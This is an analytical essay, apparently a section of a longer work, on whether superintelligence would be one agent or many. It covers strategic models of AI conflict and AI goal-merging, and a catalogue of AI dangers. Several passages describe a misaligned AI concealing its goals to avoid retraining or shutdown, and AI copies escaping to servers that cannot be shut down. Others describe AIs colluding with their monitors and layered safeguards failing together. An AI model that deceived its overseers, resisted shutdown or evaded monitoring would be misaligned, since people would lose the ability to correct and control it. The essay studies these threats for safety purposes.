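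Rivals could also combine against a leader. Suppose the leader has 30% of all military power and four rivals have 17.5% each. Any two rivals together would be stronger than the leader, so they have a good reason to ally before it grows further, much as European states allied against Napoleon. A leader that sees this coming could attack early, offer some rivals a better deal, or grow too quickly for them to organise. Coalitions therefore protect a multipolar world much better when growth is slow.

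A treaty could stop the superintelligences from fighting or wasting resources on an arms race. The world stays multipolar if members can leave the treaty whenever they like. But if they create a body that can enforce it against any of them, that body may be a singleton, even though it formed without conquest.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, mainly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world.

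Yudkowsky thought a small project might go from unimpressive to unstoppable before anyone could respond, because an AI that improved its own design would become better at finding further improvements. He argued that a few changes in design can have a very large effect, since human brains are quite similar to chimpanzee brains, yet humans gained enormously greater power.

Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations in many places. Other people copy, buy or steal them, so an innovator rarely keeps the full benefit for long. Farming and industry transformed the world and greatly benefited the places that adopted them early, but they spread to other places too. He thought AI would probably follow this pattern, with each project depending on tools and knowledge from everyone else.

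A toy example shows why it is hard for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. Suppose there are 20 projects, and each makes one improvement a month. A project that cuts itself off gets only its own improvement, while the other 19 share theirs and each get 19. If it reads everyone else's research but keeps its own secret, it gets 20, about 5% more than the others.

Now suppose self-improvement makes the secretive project 100 times as productive. It gets 119 improvements a month while the others still get 19, so it advances more than six times as fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could make a jump like this before its methods spread.

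Developments since then partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have built similar language models with similar methods, and ideas have spread quickly between them, much as Hanson expected. But a fairly simple general method has produced a wide range of abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than the idea that AI would need many separately built parts.

Innovations might also spread more slowly once AI does the research. Human researchers spread ideas by publishing papers and changing jobs, but a million AI researchers inside one company would do neither without the company's permission. Rivals could still study the company's products or steal the model. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger before superintelligence exists than after a secret project has built one.

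### The lag-attack-defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein formally modeled part of this disagreement in *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft. It seems to have remained a draft, since PhilPeople's list of Goldstein's publications doesn't include it and the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists no journal for it.

The model concerns AGIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. They need not be superintelligent when the conflict begins, but the philosophers expect any survivors to become superintelligent eventually. "Takeoff" is the period from when an AGI first exists until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers its target unless the target has already completed a defence.

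The model uses four lengths of time:

- $T$ is how long takeoff lasts.
- $L$ is the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- $A$ is the time an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- $D$ is the time it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

If the leader's takeoff starts at time 0, its attack is ready at $T + A$. The follower's defence is ready at $L + T + D$. The leader therefore wins if

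$$T + A < L + T + D, \quad \text{or} \quad A < L + D$$

In this model, takeoff time cancels out because it is the same for both AGIs, so a takeoff of ten years gives the same result as one of ten days if the other times stay the same. The follower is at a disadvantage because its defence has to be quick enough to make up for the lag.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as a bell curve. The first two rows below are their examples, and the third is the second with a different lag. Numbers after ± are standard deviations, and the unit could be days.

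| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Average of $L + D - A$ | Chance that one AGI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 | Nearly 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 | About 0.003 |
| 27 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, $L + D - A$ has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if $L + D - A$ is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

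These probabilities depend heavily on the lag. With the other times as in the second row, a lag of 20 days gives the leader about a 5% chance, and a lag of 34 days gives it about 95%. They also depend on how sure we are about the other times. If the standard deviation of the attack time is ten days instead of three, the 0.3% chance rises to about 13%. The wider uncertainty is more realistic because nobody has observed such an attack.

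The draft also shows how to find a minimum probability that one AGI prevails, without estimating exact times. The leader always wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days, and gives a total probability of 92% to the cases where the attack time is not the longest of the three. The chance that one AGI prevails is then at least 92%. It could be higher, because the leader also wins if the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time, even if each is shorter.

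#### How long attack and defence would take

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think it fairly likely that the defence time is longer than the attack time, and fairly likely that the lag is too. Their evidence for the first claim comes from cybersecurity. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random. There is a 99% chance that they find different flaws, in which case the attacker gets in. More resources help the defender, but mainly once it can find and fix nearly all the flaws.

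Limiting resources can help the defender. In the draft's example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence takes 75. The lag is still 51 days, so the defence is ready after 126 days and the leader loses.

The cybersecurity evidence is about breaking into computers, which may be only one step towards permanently disempowering a superintelligence. One with copies in several countries could lose a data centre and recover, so the attack time in the model has to include everything needed to prevent recovery.

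#### What the model assumes

The simple model makes eight assumptions:

- The leader can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue its other goals.
- The leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as possible.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- There are only two AGIs.
- An attack always succeeds against an AGI that has not completed a defence and never succeeds against one that has.
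- There is only one round of actions.
- Each chooses what to do without knowing what the other has chosen.
- They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

The draft relaxes the first four. Instead of attacking automatically, the leader can compare the value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. If $p$ is the probability that its attack succeeds, it should attack when

$$p\,u(\text{victory}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{failure}) > u(\text{no attack})$$

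where $u$ is how much it values each outcome. Suppose it values victory at 100, no attack at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if $p$ is above one third. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to −20, $p$ has to be above two thirds.

Extra rivals make a successful attack less likely. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of defeating any one rival, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of defeating all five of five rivals is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, just below the one-third threshold. But if all five run the same software, the leader might defeat them all by exploiting one flaw, and its chance could stay close to 80%. Many superintelligences therefore protect the balance of power much better if they differ from one another.

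Uncertainty about who is ahead can also discourage attacks. An AGI that might be the follower has more reason to defend, because a rival could strike while the AGI was preparing its own attack. The philosophers recommend increasing this uncertainty, because they tentatively consider multipolar worlds safer. But uncertainty can also encourage attacks, since an AGI that cannot tell how strong its rivals are may overestimate its chances.

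The remaining assumptions matter at least as much. If attacks can be repeated, the world could stay multipolar after the first and become unipolar after the tenth. If success depends on relative strength instead of a strict deadline, takeoff time may matter after all, because a faster takeoff can leave the leader much further ahead when it attacks. The model is useful for showing which quantities need estimating, but its illustrative numbers are not forecasts.

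### The gap between developers

The most visible lag today is between companies' products. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon 27 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. That gap is not a good estimate of $L$, though it happens to equal the lag that gives even odds in the table above.

A company may have a capability before it releases a model with it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and obtained mathematical results from an unreleased model, which shows that a company's best public model can lag behind its best internal one. A project close to superintelligence would have even more reason to keep its progress private, so a long lag could exist without customers seeing it. Models whose parameters anyone can download help many followers catch up at once, but a developer that wanted to stay ahead would be unlikely to publish a superintelligence.

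The same lag in time produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If capability, measured in some suitable way, doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. A close race between today's products could therefore become very uneven if progress speeds up, even if no developer falls further behind in time.

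But the time it takes to develop each new system limits how uneven the race can become. If a generation takes six months, a three-month lead is only half a generation, and the leading system would have few chances to improve itself before its rival caught up. The small gaps between current products are good evidence that several companies can compete at the current level, but much weaker evidence about how long one company would be the only one with a superintelligence.

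### Merging goals without conquest

The eighth assumption in the lag-attack-defence model, that bargaining fails, is surprising because war is usually wasteful. Suppose two superintelligences, Ada and Bo, compete for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of this and give the rest to the winner. If Ada has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to Ada and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to Bo. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave Ada between 48 and 68.

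Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational parties still fight. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or neither may be able to trust the other to keep an agreement. If one side hands over resources for peace, the other may then be stronger and have just as much reason to attack the next day. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AGIs, unless people had designed the AGIs to tell the truth and keep their promises.

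Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argued in 2019 that AIs might coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by merging their goals into one system that acts for them both. A company merger puts two sets of employees under one management but doesn't change what the employees want, whereas AIs could create a successor that wanted what they had agreed on.

Suppose the resources are a desert and a rainforest. Ada wants land for telescopes, and Bo wants land for wildlife. They value the two regions as follows.

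| | Value to Ada | Value to Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 70 | 20 |
| Rainforest | 30 | 80 |

If they divide each region in half, each gets 50. A merged system could instead maximise

$$U = w\,U_{\text{Ada}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{Bo}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on Ada's goals, between 0 and 1. With equal weights, it uses the desert for telescopes and the rainforest for wildlife, so Ada gets 70 and Bo gets 80. They both do much better than in a war or with an equal division.

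They don't have to agree on an exact weight, because the merged system makes the same choice for any $w$ between about 0.22 and 0.73. Above 0.73 it would build telescopes in both regions, and Bo would rather fight than merge on those terms.

Ada and Bo could get the same result by trading land and remaining separate, but a merger might solve the problem of trust. After a trade, each must guard against the other because each still has its own forces and goals, whereas a complete merger leaves no separate Ada to betray Bo. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that successful bargaining would favour a multipolar outcome. That is true if the bargain is a trade, but a merger produces a singleton.

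In the race ending of AI 2027, the American company's AI and its Chinese rival design a joint successor called Consensus-1. The two governments welcome it as a way to keep the peace, but it serves a compromise between the AIs' own goals. If it has one set of goals and controls both sides' resources, the two AIs have become a single agent, although neither defeated the other. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates how a merger might happen but is not evidence that one is likely.

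#### Verification and distrust

A merger solves the problem of trust only if each side can verify it. Bo would have to know that the successor has the agreed goals and that Ada has not hidden a copy of itself. Nobody can simply read a modern AI system's goals, because they depend on billions of numbers that developers understand poorly. A successor might also behave as agreed only until it was safe to stop.

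Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. Capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs analyse information differently. AIs might have less trouble with one another, because they could inspect each other's parameters, or build a successor together from the beginning and gradually transfer resources to it. But they might also be very good at deceiving each other, and inspection could reveal weaknesses that help an attacker.

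The amount of distrust that would prevent a merger depends on the alternative to merging. Suppose Bo gets 80 from an honest merger and nothing if Ada cheats. If the alternative is the war worth 32, Bo should accept as long as the chance of cheating is below 60%. If Bo could instead trade peacefully for 80 and spend 10 on defence, the alternative is worth 70, and Bo should accept only if the chance of cheating is below 12.5%. Mergers are therefore more attractive to superintelligences that expect to fight than to those that already have a stable peace.

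Small mergers might also come first. Two of the weaker powers could combine to resist the leader, which would then have more reason to find a partner. But the mergers might stop at two large blocs that distrusted each other too much to combine.

### Whether separate minds would last

Specialisation is another reason to expect many minds, because a system designed for medicine may be better at it than a system that does everything. But a single agent could create a specialist for every purpose. Evans and colleagues expect AI to be plural and social if it follows the path of earlier major evolutionary transitions, but some of those transitions turned many individuals into one. When animals evolved from single-celled organisms, their cells became far more specialised, but most lost the ability to live or reproduce on their own.

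A superintelligence could contain millions of specialised minds. They would be separate powers only if they could set their own goals, keep resources and prevent the larger system from rewriting them. Gains from specialisation help explain why a superintelligence might have many parts, but they are a reason to expect power to stay divided only if the specialists work better when nobody controls them all. This may be true of research, where independent groups can pursue ideas that a central planner would reject. A singleton could imitate this by giving some of its parts freedom, though it might not give them enough.

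Competition doesn't always favour a single winner. In a population of rock, paper, scissors players, each choice loses to another, so none can take over for good. Many species coexist for a similar reason, since the success of one creates opportunities for its predators and parasites. If each superintelligence could likewise beat some rivals but lose to others, stronger competition could make a balance between them more stable.

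Greater intelligence might be an exception if it helps against every opponent. If an agent could do everything its rivals do, and more, no rival would have an advantage over it. But this holds only if the benefits of extra intelligence keep outweighing the energy and hardware it needs. A more intelligent rival also can't copy every advantage. It can work out how a government came to power, for example, but soldiers will still follow the government's orders.

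Distance may eventually keep some minds apart whatever happens on Earth. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes over four years to arrive, so a superintelligence there would have to make most decisions by itself. Messages between planets in the solar system take hours at most. European empires governed colonies when letters took months, so these delays would probably not prevent one agent from controlling all the planets. That agent could also send copies of itself to other stars. If the copies' goals never changed, there would be many superintelligences that could hardly communicate but had no reason to fight.

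## Which dangers require a single agent

People care whether superintelligences stay separate mainly because some of them might be dangerous. If no single agent gained control, the world would avoid some of the catastrophes people associate with superintelligence, but others could still happen. Some dangers require a single agent, and some require each AI system to be highly capable. Others require only high total capability, which many ordinary systems could provide together.

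Several of these dangers also depend on whether AI systems are aligned. A system is aligned if its goals fit what people want, and misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want.

### Takeover by one misaligned system

The best-known danger is that one misaligned system takes control of the world. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. A developer builds a system whose goals conflict with people's, without realising it.
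2. The system works out that people would retrain it or shut it down if they knew, so it behaves well.
3. It becomes far more capable than any person or organisation, perhaps by doing AI research.
4. It quietly gains money, computers, human allies and weapons.
5. It acts once nobody can stop it.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky summarises the abilities Bostrom thought such a system might have. It could hack software across the world, manipulate people and design weapons that overpower armies. It could also plan well enough to avoid attempting any takeover that people might detect in time to stop it.

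This danger requires a single agent because the steps have to fit together. If one part of the system stole money and another part reported the theft, the plan would fail. The agent must also be very capable relative to everyone who might resist, including other AI systems.

*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, argues that such capability would arrive soon after human-level AI. In board games and in predicting protein structures, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. A commenter replied that the argument for a takeover becomes much more complicated if human-level systems exist for several years before the first vastly superhuman one. Those earlier systems might help people detect or resist it.

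A multipolar world therefore gives some protection against this danger, but rivals that stop a takeover may do so only to protect themselves and need not be friendly to people.

### Takeover by many human-level systems

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity even if no system were superintelligent. He imagines that around 2036 somebody trains an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computation could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1.

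The copies could earn money, rent more computers and make their own software more efficient, until there were billions of them. Most would behave well while their numbers grew. Some would look for servers that people could not shut down, for example by paying human allies to rent them or by tricking a company into thinking its servers were still doing its own work. From those servers they could make weapons and robots, and AI systems elsewhere could join them once they had a good chance of winning.

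The size of this population is very uncertain. Forethought's estimate of hundreds of thousands of copies is about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. A workforce that size would be comparable to a very large company's and could not defeat humanity by numbers alone, although Forethought expected it to grow quickly.

Limiting the number of copies might not be enough either. Karnofsky points out that if people ran only a few human-level systems, the world would still be full of computers that could run more. A single escaped system could copy itself onto rented or hacked servers and build up a population.

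Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AI systems would work together against people, and leaves the reasons for another time. This assumption matters most when he considers whether a balance of power between companies and governments would protect us. He replies that the important thing is how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans. That is true if the AIs are all on one side, but two systems can have goals that conflict with each other as much as with ours.

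Suppose ten companies run equally large populations of AIs, and a revolt succeeds if at least six populations join. If each population has an independent 30% chance of joining, the revolt has about a 5% chance of succeeding. If all ten run the same model and would make the same choice, the chance is 30%. The attack on Hugging Face makes coordination between copies more plausible.

So this danger requires enough agents to agree on one thing for long enough, but it doesn't require a unitary agent. Their total capability must be very high, though none of them needs to be more capable than a skilled person.

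### Catastrophes that nobody plans

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes catastrophes that do not need even an agreement among AI systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several versions of a story called the Production Web:

1. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly everyone automates.
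3. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than people can. Between them they come to supply everything they need, including robots and new software.
4. They sell people excellent goods very cheaply, so regulators cannot show that they are doing any harm.
5. People eventually realise that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on them and cannot shut them down.
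6. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

In another version, software replaces engineers before managers, and the ending is the same. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Fixing or shutting down one company would similarly do little to stop the Production Web, because another would take over its role.

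A reader who reviewed the post criticized these stories for assuming that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for decades, and customers can object. The effect of competition also depends on how much protecting people slows a company's growth. Suppose companies that ignore human welfare double in size every year, while another spends 1% of its output on protecting people and so grows by 99%. After ten years, it is only about 5% smaller than the others. But if it has to wait for human approval and so doubles only every two years, it ends up 32 times smaller. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to human control than to the resources people need to survive.

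The companies in the story also come to pursue goals that their boards do not share. If each company's AI reliably did what its board wanted, the boards could presumably tell their AIs not to destroy the oxygen supply, although they might still fail to agree on limits that bound all of them. The Production Web is therefore partly a story about misaligned systems. One reviewer of Critch's post praised it for showing that the problem "is not about agency", while another thought the biggest problems do involve agency and called the post a distraction from them.

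Critch's "Flash War" scenario requires much less capable AI. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, reports an attack that never happened and starts a war that kills everyone. Leaving the final decision to a person does not help if that person has orders to trust the system. The danger comes from the weapons and the policy of retaliation, so the AI could be quite simple.

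### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a war and without anyone noticing when it happens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need human work. This need matters at least as much as the deliberate influence of consumers and voters. A government that starves its workers loses its tax revenue, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

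"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a future in which AI gradually becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role. Companies and governments that refuse to use it fall behind. As workers lose their wages, they also lose influence as consumers, and governments that tax AI profits have less reason to listen to them. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. This process doesn't require AI systems to seek power or cooperate with each other, and each system might do exactly what its user asked.

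Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive 60% of all income today, and over some decades the economy grows a hundredfold while their share falls to 1%. Their total income rises by two thirds, so they might feel richer while having almost no say in what the economy produces. But if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people could afford only a sixth as much of either as before. Their disempowerment would then be absolute, because they might struggle to meet basic needs.

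Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious solution, having the state tax AI companies and give the money to citizens, makes people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison suggests a tendency, but there are exceptions. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably helped by the strong institutions it had before it found oil. Countries that protect people's political power before AI replaces their work may therefore do much better than those that wait.

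The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If progress stopped while people were still needed for a large part of the economy, they would keep much of their influence. But AI could become able to replace most workers even if progress stopped well short of superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment thus requires AI systems that are cheap and together highly capable, but it doesn't require a single agent or any system that surpasses the best humans.

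### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Some dangers arise only when there are several agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides these into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Suppose two AI systems each control an ambulance, and two accidents happen at once. If each picks an accident at random without telling the other, there is a 50% chance that both ambulances go to the same one, so someone may die even though both systems are perfectly aligned. Communication or an agreed rule solves this case, but much larger networks may not have time to agree on a rule.

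In conflict, agents pursue different goals and harm each other or bystanders in the process. This can happen even if every agent is aligned with its own user, because the users may be enemies.

Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. The case studies that Hammond and colleagues collected include pricing software at German petrol stations. Software could keep prices high without any agreement or exchange of messages if it learned that undercutting a rival isn't worthwhile. Suppose two stations each earn £1,000 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns £1,500 a day until its rival responds, after which both earn £400 a day. If the rival takes a week to respond, undercutting earns an extra £3,500 first, which might be tempting. If the rival's software responds within minutes, undercutting earns almost nothing extra and starts a price war.

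None of this requires AGI, let alone superintelligence. Expensive petrol isn't a catastrophe, but the same mechanisms become more dangerous as agents gain control over power grids or weapons. It would be especially dangerous for AI systems to collude with the AI systems that people rely on to monitor them.

### Would several superintelligences be safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who devised the lag-attack-defence model, think that several superintelligences would probably be safer than one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned and a single system defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of a good outcome. But if a large population survives, about 10% of its members will be aligned and can advocate for people. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

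The argument needs a fairly large population, and it needs the systems to succeed or fail independently.

| Number of systems | Chance that at least one is aligned, if independent | Chance if all share the same faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the row for five systems may be more realistic than the row for 100. These companies also use similar training methods and data. If a method makes one system misaligned, it may well do the same to the others, and a million copies of one model could easily be all aligned or all misaligned. In the extreme case, where all the systems are aligned or misaligned together, a large population carries the same 10% risk as a single system.

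Shared faults can also be hard to see. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when agents with the same weakness reach the same wrong answer, the people in charge may take their agreement as confirmation that the answer is right.

Developers could make their systems more different from one another, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this would make it harder to align them all with the same technique. Adding more AGI projects also makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all. Even if 10% of the systems are aligned, they may hold less than 10% of the power, since the constraints that keep them aligned could make them slightly less capable.

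A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* noted that having several leading AIs makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, but also that at least one is badly aligned. Which of these matters more depends on the danger. Extra systems help if people need one powerful ally to resist a takeover, but they make things worse if a single system can kill everyone by releasing an engineered disease. If each system has a 1% chance of doing this, the risk is 1% with one system and about 63% with 100 independent ones.

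Wars between superintelligences could also kill people who took no part in them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent conflict could make it safer to gamble on one system, although they still tentatively prefer several. Suppose aligned advocates give people a 60% chance of surviving as long as there is peace, and a war would kill everyone. Several systems are then better than the 10% gamble if the chance of war is below about 83%. Even a 1% risk each year would exceed that threshold over 200 years, adding up to about 87%. The argument for several superintelligences therefore requires that the annual risk of war fall over time.

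### Safeguards for many systems

Aligning each system separately would not prevent all these dangers, so some researchers want to make the whole network safer. *Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper that proposed patchwork AGI, recommends four layers of protection: the design of the markets where agents trade, basic safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade in an environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check their outputs before those outputs affected the real world.

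The main weakness of this plan, as the researchers say, is that it depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, all four miss only one event in 10,000. But if one event in 100 has a feature that defeats every layer, at least one in 100 gets through, about 100 times as many. This could happen if the monitoring systems and the agents they monitor use the same model.

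Human checks are also difficult to scale. If a million agents each produced ten outputs a day and one person could properly check 500 a day, the network would need 20,000 checkers. Companies would have a strong incentive to check less. When something went wrong, so many agents might have contributed that nobody could tell which agent or owner was responsible.

Evans and colleagues rely more on institutions that check each other. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI checked whether the government's own risk assessments were constitutional. Each system would have explicit values suited to its role, such as transparency or due process. This seems better than asking a few officials with spreadsheets to supervise thousands of fast AI systems, and it could make it much harder for any one institution to take over.

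But checks between institutions do not necessarily protect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' influence over each other does not inherently favor human values, so it can spread harm as well as prevent it. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its wealth for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. A government's AI might prevent a company from gaining too much power while the government and the company both became less responsive to citizens. The proposal therefore protects better against takeover than against gradual disempowerment, unless people keep enough power to change or replace the institutions.

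The table shows the minimum that each danger requires.

| Danger | Unitary agent | High capability in each system | High total capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one misaligned system | Yes | Yes, far above people and rival systems | Yes |
| Takeover by many human-level systems | No, but they must cooperate against people | No, about human level is enough | Yes |
| Production Web | No | No, specialised systems are enough | Yes, enough to run an economy without people |
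| Gradual disempowerment | No | No, but AI must be cheaper or better than people in most roles | Yes |
| Flash War | No | No | No, only control over powerful weapons |
| War between superintelligences that kills bystanders | No, it needs at least two agents | Yes | Yes |
| Miscoordination | No, it needs at least two agents | No | No, but the harm depends on what the agents control |
| Collusion | No, it needs at least two agents | No | No, but the harm depends on what the agents control |

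## How each definition classifies a world of many AI systems

A takeover by millions of human-level AI systems could be as bad for people as a takeover by one superintelligence. Whether a ban on superintelligence would prevent a takeover by many human-level systems depends on how the ban defines "superintelligence".

The table applies nine of the earlier definitions to the five cases from the start: the lone system, the million copies under one operator, the market of specialised services, the superhuman rivals, and the crowd of competing human-level systems. The lone system, each rival and the market as a whole are assumed to outperform every human organisation by a wide margin and work at least ten times as fast. The copies are assumed to work at human speed. Small exceptions such as noughts and crosses are ignored. Brackets show the part of the definition most responsible for a "no" or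 an "undecided".

| Definition | Lone system | Copies | Market | Rivals | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | No (breadth) | Undecided (bearer) | Yes | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Yes | No (breadth) | No (bearer) | Yes | No |
| Bostrom, 2014, general | Yes | No (breadth) | Undecided (bearer) | Yes | No |
| Bostrom, 2014, collective form | No (bearer) | No (margin) | Yes | No (bearer) | No |
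| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No (breadth) | No (bearer) | Yes | No |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Yes | Undecided (breadth) | Undecided (bearer) | Yes | No |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Undecided (comparison class) | No (comparison class) | Undecided (comparison class) | Undecided (comparison class) | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Undecided (comparison class) | No (comparison class) | Undecided (bearer) | Undecided (comparison class) | No |
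| *From AGI to ASI* | Yes | No (breadth) | Yes | Yes | No |

Legg and Hutter's score is left out because it has no threshold. Bostrom's speed and quality forms depend on how the systems think, and the Kardashev-style scale requires sustained self-improvement, but the cases don't specify either.

### What changes the answers

Every definition in the table classifies the lone system and the rival systems the same way. If a definition counts one such system as a superintelligence, it also counts each of several such systems as one, no matter who holds power.

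Both are undecided when the standard is humanity as a whole. Suppose the lone system does as much engineering in a year as fifty of the largest companies. It would easily outperform any one of them, but perhaps not all the world's engineers together. On work that people can't divide, such as finding the key idea in a proof, humanity as a whole may do no better than its best small group, in which case the system would already be ahead.

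Whether the market counts as a superintelligence depends mainly on what kind of thing each definition allows to be superintelligent. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes companies, and a market is even less like a single intellect than a company is. Yudkowsky and Soares require a mind that steers towards outcomes, and a market has no outcome of its own to steer towards. Bostrom's 2014 book is harder to apply. Its general definition requires "an intellect", but the book also treats collective superintelligence as a form of superintelligence. The market fits that form well unless humanity as a whole counts as an existing cognitive system.

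*From AGI to ASI* includes markets of AGIs among its routes to superintelligence, so the answer in the table is "yes". But the paper's threshold for superintelligence involves putting the system to work on a single problem. No customer can do that with a whole market, so a strict tester might conclude that a market doesn't meet the threshold.

Counting the copies as one system makes less difference to how they are classified. Together, they could do the 200,000 person-years of work of DeepMind's expert groups in about ten weeks. But they would still not meet most definitions, which cover nearly all domains, including work that can't be divided, such as playing chess or writing a novel. If only divisible work counted, they would far surpass any individual. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, so their definition doesn't settle whether the copies qualify.

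A million copies of a typical worker also wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which requires vastly outperforming every existing organisation, because Walmart already has more than a million employees. If the copies worked 100 times as fast, several of these answers would change from "no" to "undecided".

The margin matters little in the table because most of the cases assume a wide one. If the margin were slight, the lone system would still meet Morris and colleagues' standard but not Good's.

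No definition in the table counts the many AI systems together as a superintelligence. The RAND author compared a group of AI systems only with its own members, and Weyl's ancient institutions are superintelligent only compared with an individual. The many systems could qualify by either of these much lower standards.

Many AI systems could together change the world a great deal even if they meet no serious definition of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* describes a "Cognitive Industrialization" in which the work today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. The paper predicts effects on jobs, education and politics even if the best systems hardly improve.

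### The Future of Life Institute's statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

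CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a definition of superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human separately or all humans together. Ordinary usage favours the first reading, since a girl who is taller than all the boys in her class is taller than each of them.

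The statement's purpose also supports a broader reading of its ban. If the ban applied only to AI that outperformed humanity collectively, developers could legally build a system more capable than any company or government without first showing that anyone could control it.

The wording doesn't specify whether a superintelligence must be a single system or could be a group of them. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, told CBS News in September 2026 that a "massive cluster of AIs" smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count". No member of such a cluster would have to be superhuman. But his example meets the highest standard anyone has proposed, so it leaves open whether a cluster would count if it outperformed every individual human but not humanity together. His remark also doesn't change the text that other people signed.

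### Definitions in American bills

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as artificial intelligence that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can let a device or piece of software work effectively by itself for a long time in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives.
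- It can let a device or piece of software "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in most domains or tasks.
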